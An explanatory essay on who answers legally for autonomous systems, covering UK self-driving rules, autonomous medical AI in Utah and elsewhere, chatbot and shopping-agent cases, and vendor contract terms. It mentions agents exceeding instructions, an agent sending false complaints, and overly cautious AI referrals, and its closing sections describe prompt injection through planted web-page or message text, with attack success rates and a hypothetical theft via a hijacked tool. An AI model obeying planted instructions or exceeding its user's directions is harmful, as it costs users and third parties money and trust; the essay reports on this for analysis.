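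Misleading names can cause accidents before any of these rules apply. From 7 January 2027, businesses marketing a vehicle to British users may use eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving", only if the government has authorised or listed the vehicle as able to drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "autonomous emergency braking" remains acceptable because it describes one feature. A broader offence covers other wording likely to make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, and the department intends to use it for terms such as "robotaxi" and "AI driver".

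Tesla has renamed its Full Self-Driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links the new name to Tesla's efforts to win approval in the EU and Britain. Under the British rules, Tesla would have struggled to keep the old name for a system that needs supervision.

### A lorry with a muddy sensor

Mondaq's guide for transport managers describes a self-driving lorry that returns to its depot in winter with dirt covering a forward-facing sensor. It is due out again at 5am, and nobody checks the sensor. On the road, the lorry fails to detect another vehicle correctly. Suppose the cab is empty, and the lorry hits a car and breaks the car driver's leg.

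The injured driver claims from the lorry's insurer without needing to know who should have cleaned the sensor. The software company, as the authorised self-driving entity, must explain why the lorry drove with mud obscuring its sensor. Under the draft principles, a vehicle should detect its own limits. The company may face a penalty if its software failed to detect the mud, or detected it and kept driving. It avoids one only if the licensed operator's breach of its own requirements was the whole cause, so the depot's failure to clean the sensor does not automatically excuse the company.

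The fleet operator answers for sending the lorry out. Its managers would have to show who inspected the lorry, what warnings they received and who had the authority to keep it in the depot. It is less clear which rules they would have broken, because the Act describes the licensed operator's job as dealing with problems during a journey, and the mud was there before the journey began. Hauliers already need a separate goods vehicle licence, which requires them to maintain vehicles and report defects, and another Mondaq article raises the question of how the two systems will work together.

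The Act does not regulate the maintenance contractor as such. But the contractor could be liable for negligence if it had agreed to clean the sensors and a mechanic forgot, and the insurer could try to recover the compensation from it. The mechanic can explain the missed inspection, but probably not why the software relied on a blocked sensor.

If there had been a user-in-charge in the cab, they would have been immune from prosecution for the collision itself. They could still have committed an offence by switching on the self-driving feature when the dirt made this obviously dangerous. Mud caked on the windscreen would be obvious, but dirt on a small sensor under a bumper might not be, especially if the lorry gave no warning.

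Mondaq's guide also gives the hypothetical example of a fleet that receives notice of an important software update on a Wednesday, postpones it until the weekend and has an accident on the Friday. If the notice made clear that the update was critical to safety, the insurer would still pay an injured stranger but might reclaim the money from the fleet.

Kiener's worry about too many people being responsible applies to the lorry, since the company, the fleet and the contractor may each bear some responsibility. The law specifies whom the injured driver should approach first for compensation, but it does not specify whom she should ask for an explanation or give her a right to one.

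### What is in force in December 2026

The insurance scheme has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles on a government list. The 2024 Act will replace that list with authorisation. Since January 2026, the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have also covered software. Permits for self-driving taxi and bus services became available on 15 May, and a week later companies could apply to join a pilot scheme, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

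Authorisation, the user-in-charge's immunity, operator licensing and the accident inspectors still require further steps. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September, and no approved version seems to have appeared by early December. In late September, insurers were still waiting for a further consultation on the wider rules. The government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

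Taxi-style services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which counts as given if the authority does not answer within six weeks. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers the issues London should consider, including road danger and how the vehicles deal with the emergency services. In July, Simmons & Simmons expected the first pilot services to carry passengers before the end of the year. Passengers may therefore ride in self-driving taxis before Britain has the inspectors who are supposed to investigate their crashes.

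## AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor

British law will make a company answer for a self-driving car. In American medicine, some developers have offered to answer for their systems without a law requiring it. One makes an eye-screening system that has diagnosed patients without a doctor's review since 2018. Another, Doctronic, has a system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Doctors still check every renewal, but the state has agreed in principle to let the system work without that check.

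### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The screening system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, lets patients be examined at the clinic where they already go for their diabetes.

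A member of staff photographs each retina twice. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are clear enough, and if they aren't, the staff member takes them again. A second algorithm checks for signs of disease, such as tiny haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Within seconds it gives one of two results, either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that the patient doesn't have more than mild retinopathy. No doctor looks at the photographs before the system gives its result, so the diagnosis is an autonomous action.

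*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites across the United States. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs for the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients and scanned their retinas. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the system's results, and their grades were the reference standard. Both a system result and an expert grade were available for 819 patients.

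IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy. This detection rate, called sensitivity, was 87.2% in the trial's statistical model. The system also correctly cleared 556 of the 621 patients without that condition. This rate, called specificity, was 90.7% after a correction for the researchers' deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

Before the trial, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, with advice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Both estimates exceeded the targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below 85%. The trial passed its statistical test, which only required ruling out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. Another 40 patients had no reference grade. If the system had been wrong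 about all of them, its sensitivity would still have been 80.7%.

What these percentages mean for a clinic's own patients depends on how many of them have the disease. Of the 500 patients the researchers recruited without targeting high-risk people, 97 (about 19%) had it. The table applies the trial's results to 1,000 patients at disease rates of 20% and 10%.

| Of 1,000 patients | If 20% have the disease | If 10% have the disease |
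|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 174 | 87 |
| Missed | 26 | 13 |
| Correctly cleared | 726 | 816 |
| Wrongly referred | 74 | 84 |

These figures leave out the roughly 4% of patients whose photographs the system cannot read. At the higher rate, 70% of the people the system refers have the disease, compared with only about half at the lower rate, although the test is equally good in both cases.

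A wrongly referred patient has only an unnecessary visit and some worry, because a specialist examines everyone before treatment. A miss is worse, since the disease may go untreated until the next yearly examination. The system missed four of the 51 patients whose photographs or scans showed sight-threatening disease, but it detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when measured against the same kind of standard. Those doctors examined different patients, so I put more weight on attendance. If fewer than half of patients see a specialist on time, and the 200 with the disease are no more likely to go than the rest, even a perfect specialist would find fewer than 100 of them.

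The trial also shows why a laboratory result isn't enough. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. A clinic relying on that figure would have expected the system to miss six of the 200 people, but it missed 26 in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues think the difference came partly from the stricter reference standard and partly from having beginners take the photographs.

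Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR, and the company paid for the trial. To protect the result, an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

### Accepting liability for a diagnosis

A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs could hardly defend a diagnosis based on them. The maker of IDx-DR therefore accepts liability in its contracts, an arrangement that the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. The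 policy benefits the AMA's members, who might otherwise have to pay, but the developer is also the party that can measure and reduce the errors.

It helps that the system looks for only one disease in one kind of photograph and gives one of two results, because its maker knows in advance what a harmful mistake will look like. The commander who signs a "blank check" for a robot army does not know what mistakes the army will make. The maker also promises to pay money rather than accept a prison sentence, which avoids Kiener's objection to punishing people who did nothing wrong.

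A known error rate lets an insurer price the promise. Suppose that one in every 1,000 patients whose disease the system misses wins a $200,000 claim. With 26 misses per 1,000 examinations, the expected cost is about $5 per examination. If the sensitivity were only 75%, there would be 50 misses and the cost would be $10. An insurer that didn't know which figure was right would probably base its price on the worse one, or refuse to provide cover. Insurance also lets a small company pay a large claim.

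The error rate applies to a particular version of the system, used in a particular way. When the maker paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes only one image per eye, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study.

The clinic still has to choose suitable patients, take the photographs, pass on the result and arrange the referral. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of vision, so a clinic would have no evidence for using a clear result to reassure such a patient. A clear result doesn't rule out other eye diseases either. In the trial, 6 of 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma received a clear result, as did 13 of 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. Patients have to keep the appointment with the specialist. A contract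 between the developer and the clinic settles which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't normally stop a patient from suing the clinic.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Renewing a prescription is a much broader task, because it involves many drugs and depends on what patients say about themselves. Utah's legislature created an AI office in 2024 that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

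The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs, then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. In January the company charged $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

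The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and thyroid disease, as well as birth control. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, officially, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The system must refer a case to a doctor if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, is medically complex or involves conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription at a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer the renewal to a doctor.

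The agreement reduces the doctor's role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors check only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The state requires consistent safety in one phase before the next begins. Progress has been slower than the company hoped. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, found that nine months after the announcement, a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The original 12-month term ended that month, and it isn't clear from public reports whether the state has granted the one extension the agreement allows.

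### Agreement with doctors

In its application, Doctronic cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of 500 cases. The cases were urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals, so the result is weak evidence that the system can tell when a long-term drug has stopped being suitable.

The pilot's own results, which the state published in May, are more relevant. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot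 program in Utah*). Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's referrals and found the rest too cautious.

At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would want more information about 65 of them, and about 22 would have neither doctor's support. Without prior review, all 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. Most would probably do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that the company had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that nobody had reported a serious incident.

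These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. In the IDx-DR trial, experts examined better images of the same eyes, but in Utah, Doctronic's own doctors judged the renewals from the information the AI had collected, so the doctors and the AI could both miss a problem the patient never mentioned. The sample was small. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation has begun.

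Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, at 95% confidence). If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases did, it could still be as high as 0.24%. The reviews can reveal common mistakes, but not a rare interaction that harms one patient in 10,000.

### Malpractice insurance and the small print

Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI system and holds the system to the same standard as a doctor. The agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and preserves patients' right to sue.

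The company's terms of service contradicted this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reported in May that the terms denied any liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance generally pays only if the insured party is liable, so if a court had enforced these terms, the insurance might have paid an injured patient very little. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's slides now list changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

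The risk is harder to price than it was for eye screening. At $4 per renewal, the company needs 50,000 renewals to cover one payment of $200,000. It could afford such a payment only if serious claims were extremely rare, and a few hundred reviewed cases are too few to show that. An insurer can use its experience with human doctors as a guide only if the AI makes similar mistakes about as often.

A doctor's name may still appear on a renewal that the doctor never saw. Utah has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, provided they had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The agreement prevents one form of the moral crumple zone that Elish described, but it doesn't cover civil claims. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided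 whether the company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

### Objections from doctors and the state's replies

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an unsuitable drug for years.

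State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that doctors were reviewing every renewal, and that patients must see a doctor at regular intervals. These were good reasons not to stop the first phase, but a weaker answer to the board's main worry about what would happen once doctors no longer reviewed renewals beforehand.

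Critics also objected that the system isn't required to see a patient's full medical record. The AI office noted in its memorandum that human prescribers often lack it too, and that a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency 30-day refill without asking the prescriber. But the office conceded that pharmacists and emergency doctors can see the patient, and that missing records matter most for chronic conditions, which are the conditions the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor online, without requiring either. A requirement might have shut out people without a regular doctor, who have the most to gain.

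The office was stricter about particular drugs, proposing to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and to require laboratory results for some blood thinners and a diuretic. All were on a list that supposedly excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, so the board had good reason to be concerned. The state has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

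The AMA wants developers to accept liability, but does not think that their doing so makes autonomous prescribing acceptable. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says that AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as humans, and doubts that it can. The published results do not come close to supporting the claim by Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A better argument for the pilot is that missed medication also harms people. The state cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year from patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Some patients stop because renewing a prescription is difficult, but the state doesn't yet have robust evidence that the AI helps.

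Federal regulators have largely left Doctronic's AI alone. IDx-DR needed the FDA's authorisation, but Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think the company has moved into an area the FDA regulates. The FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its remit. Utah therefore has to judge safety largely by itself, without a trial like the one for IDx-DR. Mello also warns of "scope creep", where a company changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

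Utah has since gone further. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. This time the company met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The drugs carry less risk than many on Doctronic's list, but the AI also has to diagnose the condition.

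### A patient who forgets to mention a painkiller

Suppose doctors no longer review renewals beforehand, and a woman asks Doctronic to renew her apixaban, a blood thinner. She recently started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and taking the two together raises her risk of bleeding. She bought the ibuprofen without a prescription, so Surescripts has no record of it. The system asks about other medicines, she doesn't think to mention the ibuprofen, and it renews the apixaban. Two weeks later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

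The AI office's memorandum proposed that the system ask every patient on this drug about painkillers of this kind, and pass the case to a doctor if the answer is yes. Doctronic could hardly justify the renewal if it had left this question out, but it would have a much better defence if the system had asked and she had said no. According to minutes published by the State of Utah, the board's chairman, Alan Smith, said that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives. A doctor also depends on that information, but one who saw her limp might have asked about her knee.

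Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether they have received prescribing advice from AI.

She would need the system's records to find out which questions it asked. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, and the state can demand information from the company. But the agreement exempts the AI from the rule that telehealth providers must keep medical records and give patients access to them, so she might have to sue to see the log.

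## Agents that advise, buy and contract for someone

Doctronic agreed in writing to take responsibility for its software. People who take advice from a company's chatbot, or use an AI agent to shop, usually have no such promise. Courts have so far treated the software as a tool and looked for the person or company using it. That party is easy to identify when the chatbot is on a company's own website, but a shopping agent involves a user, a developer and a shop, and each may blame another.

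### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not accept claims after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied in time. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

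Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more trustworthy than another, and they did not have to check one against the other.

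This was liability for negligence, so Air Canada could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. But it gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, let alone how anyone had tested it. It also relied on contract terms without producing them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (He seems to have added up the two tickets wrongly, which cost Moffatt $10.)

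Moffatt got the money but never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that American courts will rule the same way. According to the Cyprus Mail, California has since barred defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI itself.

### Ten air purifiers

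American law dealt with automated purchases long before today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without human review. Under the act, these programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about the deal.

The word "agent" is a little misleading, because in law an agent is normally a person who acts for someone else. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. That makes a purchase through the program harder to disown than a purchase by an employee who had no authority to make it, which an employer can sometimes disown.

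Suppose a woman tells her shopping assistant to buy one air purifier for $180. The assistant orders ten, and the shop charges her card $1,800. The checkout page showed the quantity before the assistant confirmed the order.

The woman probably has a contract for ten. The 1999 model law's rule for undoing mistakes was written for a person who types "10" instead of "1" into a shop's automated system. It applies only if the system gave the person no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the person reports it promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the goods and has not benefited from them. Here her own assistant made the mistake, and the checkout page offered a chance to correct it.

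General contract law may help her more, since a court can release a buyer if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the order was a mistake. An order of ten air purifiers for a one-bedroom flat might give the seller reason to know, but an order of ten batteries would not. In practice, her best option would be the shop's returns policy.

Her bank is unlikely to refund her either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability when somebody else uses the card without authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. The limit is $50 for credit cards. For debit cards it is also $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of finding out, and higher after that. The woman gave the assistant her card and told it to buy an air purifier, so the bank can argue that she authorised the purchase and that only the quantity was wrong.

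Some banks have started to settle this question in their terms. *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, quotes JPMorgan Chase terms that make users responsible for an agent even "if it performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". A bank cannot contract out of the federal limits, but it can try to define in advance what the customer has authorised.

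If a human assistant had bought the ten purifiers, the shop might still have been able to hold the woman to the order, but she could have claimed the money back from the assistant. With software, she can claim only from the company that supplied it. She can easily explain what she asked for, but to show why she got ten, she would need a record of whether the software misread her request or the shop's page had the wrong quantity prefilled.

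### The user's permission and the website's

A customer can permit an assistant to use her account with a shop, but the shop may object. Amazon has been suing the AI company Perplexity over this since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity let users send the assistant there anyway, without the identifying signal that would have helped Amazon block it.

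Amazon's case against Perplexity relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon until the case was decided. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

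Chesney followed a 2016 ruling in favour of Facebook, which Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* summarises. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website may shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with it. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, where the friend's permission does not oblige the bank to let him in.

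The Ninth Circuit lifted Chesney's order on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the browser runs on the user's own computer and sends screenshots of what it displays to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, with Comet as a tool.

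The court therefore did not have to decide whether the user's permission outweighs the website's refusal. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in computer-crime law, on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence.

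The reasoning is weakest on the question of who controls the agent. A user may ask only for toilet paper, while software on Perplexity's servers works out how to move through the site. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that a software industry association made a similar objection in a brief supporting Amazon, arguing that the court had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control. The association also complained that companies could no longer tell when they answer for what their agents do. Eric Goldman, who runs the law blog that published McCarthy's analysis, expects courts to examine what each developer does to help its users. The developer would at some point become the one acting, but nobody has yet defined that point.

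The ruling also raises the question of whether users are liable. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its headline that an agent can't break the hacking law but its user might. Someone shopping through their own account seems unlikely to be prosecuted. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that merely breaking a website's conditions is not hacking under the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision. But it may be a breach of contract. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to its customers, and the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon remains free to regulate them through its terms. Amazon would probably sooner block the agent or close an account than sue a customer over a small purchase.

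On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint, and it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

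Amazon says that agents should identify themselves and leave if a shop objects, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising. Both can be right, because knowing that a customer is an agent makes it easier for a shop to check a strange order or trace a fault, but also lets the shop shut out every assistant except its own.

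### "Solely responsible"

A business that wants to recover its losses from the developer will first have to read its contract. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (archived June 2026) make customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking them, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (copy from November 2026) have much the same effect, though they don't seem to use the word "solely". Under those terms, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, and "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account."

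These clauses fit a chatbot better than an agent. An employee can read a chatbot's draft letter before sending it, but an agent may make a payment overnight, when nobody is there to check it. A firm that buys an agent to avoid reviewing each action has still agreed to decide where review is needed, and the developer can cite the contract in its defence if the firm decides wrongly.

The caps on liability matter even more. Both companies generally limit what they owe a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, though OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Suppose the wholesale firm from the first section had bought its payment assistant on terms like these for £30 a month. Even if the firm could prove that the developer's carelessness caused the £18,000 loss, it could recover at most £360, or 2% of the loss. Reworked, a publication about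 workplace technology, reports that such caps are typical and that every major supplier of AI to businesses disclaims any guarantee that its outputs are accurate.

Developers have a fair argument for capping their liability. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR could accept liability because it knew what the system would be used for and how often it made mistakes. A company selling a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write birthday cards or move money. The customer chooses the task, grants access to the bank account and can set a spending limit. If liability were unlimited, careful customers would have to pay higher prices to cover losses caused by reckless ones.

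But this argument supports making customers responsible for how they use the model, not for defects that only the developer can find. If an update made the model ten times more likely to misread invoices, the firm could not have discovered this from its own settings. A £360 cap gives the developer little financial reason to warn a small customer, though the developer may still care about its reputation.

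None of this binds people outside the contract. The volunteer whom a coding agent accused of discrimination never accepted any company's terms, so he has not agreed to a cap on liability or promised not to sue the developer. If the law gives him a claim against the developer, two other parties cannot waive it for him, though they can agree which of them ultimately bears the cost.

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover claims made against another. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the customer must cover certain claims by outsiders, such as those arising from data the customer supplied or from a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic covers claims that authorised use of its service infringes intellectual property. If a customer goes bankrupt, its promise is worth little, and the developer still has to deal with the injured person's claim.

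An outsider's claim may still fail, because the volunteer would have to show that the developer was careless or its product defective, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. Courts have begun to let such cases proceed. Dickinson Wright notes that in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company.

### Senator Warner's draft

Senator Mark Warner wants the law to require agents to serve the people who use them. He published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026, to gather comments before introducing it formally. The draft's summary calls for agents with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests before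 their own.

*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) sets out the main duties. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It may not hand its authority to another agent without express permission. It must record its actions in real time and make the record available to the user. Companies would have to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency.

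The draft would help the woman with ten air purifiers, because buying ten went against her directions and the record would help her prove it. Her position today is much weaker. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI companies to accept duties of loyalty, looked at the terms of four consumer AI products and found that none accepted such duties.

It would also change the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Online platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to provide an interface for agents that users choose, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. If the agent was registered, the user's permission would then carry much more weight against the website's refusal.

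Since software loses nothing by breaking a duty, these duties matter only if the company behind the agent has to answer for a breach. Goodman doubts that even willing companies can fully control their agents, or that anyone can easily verify an agent's loyalty. The draft lets independent bodies certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply unless someone proved otherwise. If the tests were weak, certification could protect companies more than users.

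An agent's duty to its user doesn't protect anyone else. An agent could follow its user's instructions while sending a small shop many false complaints to get refunds.

### Instructions planted in a web page

An agent may also follow a stranger's instructions as though they came from the user. To do its work, it must read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, and someone may have planted instructions in them. The same model processes both this text and the user's request. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that this is very dangerous in a browser because, to make a purchase for a user, the agent has to act as that user, with access to the accounts where the user is logged in.

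Developers have reduced the risk but not removed it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that, across 123 test cases, attacks on a version of Claude that controls a browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November 2025 Anthropic had cut the rate to about 1% with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its methods. It still considered this a meaningful risk.

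*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. These figures are at least a year old, and the best models of late 2026 may resist such attempts better.

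A 1% success rate for attackers is worse than a 1% rate of ordinary mistakes, because an attacker chooses what a successful attack will do and can keep trying. Ordinary mistakes happen more or less by chance, and many are harmless. If 10,000 shopping agents read a page with a planted instruction that works 1% of the time, about 100 of them will follow it, and reaching the other 9,900 takes the attacker almost no extra effort or money.

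Users and deployers can limit the damage from manipulation, even though they can't make the model itself more resistant to it. A shopping assistant with a $200 prepaid card can lose at most $200. If an assistant can pay only approved suppliers, it cannot send money to a new account, whatever instructions it reads. Asking the user to approve each purchase also helps, though people who approve hundreds of harmless purchases may stop checking them.

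No court seems to have settled whether American payment law protects a consumer whose assistant followed a planted instruction. If a thief steals her card details and uses them, the law treats the payment as unauthorised and limits her loss. If a fraudster persuades her to send the money herself, the bank usually doesn't have to refund it. A payment made by a hijacked assistant falls between the two, because she didn't choose it but a tool she had authorised made it. The Ninth Circuit's description of an assistant as the user's tool might help the bank, although the court was interpreting a different law.

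### A hijacked tool at an exchange

Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange builds an AI tool to help its staff process withdrawals. After months of preparation, thieves plant an instruction in a message that the tool reads, and the tool sends them $50 million of customers' coins.

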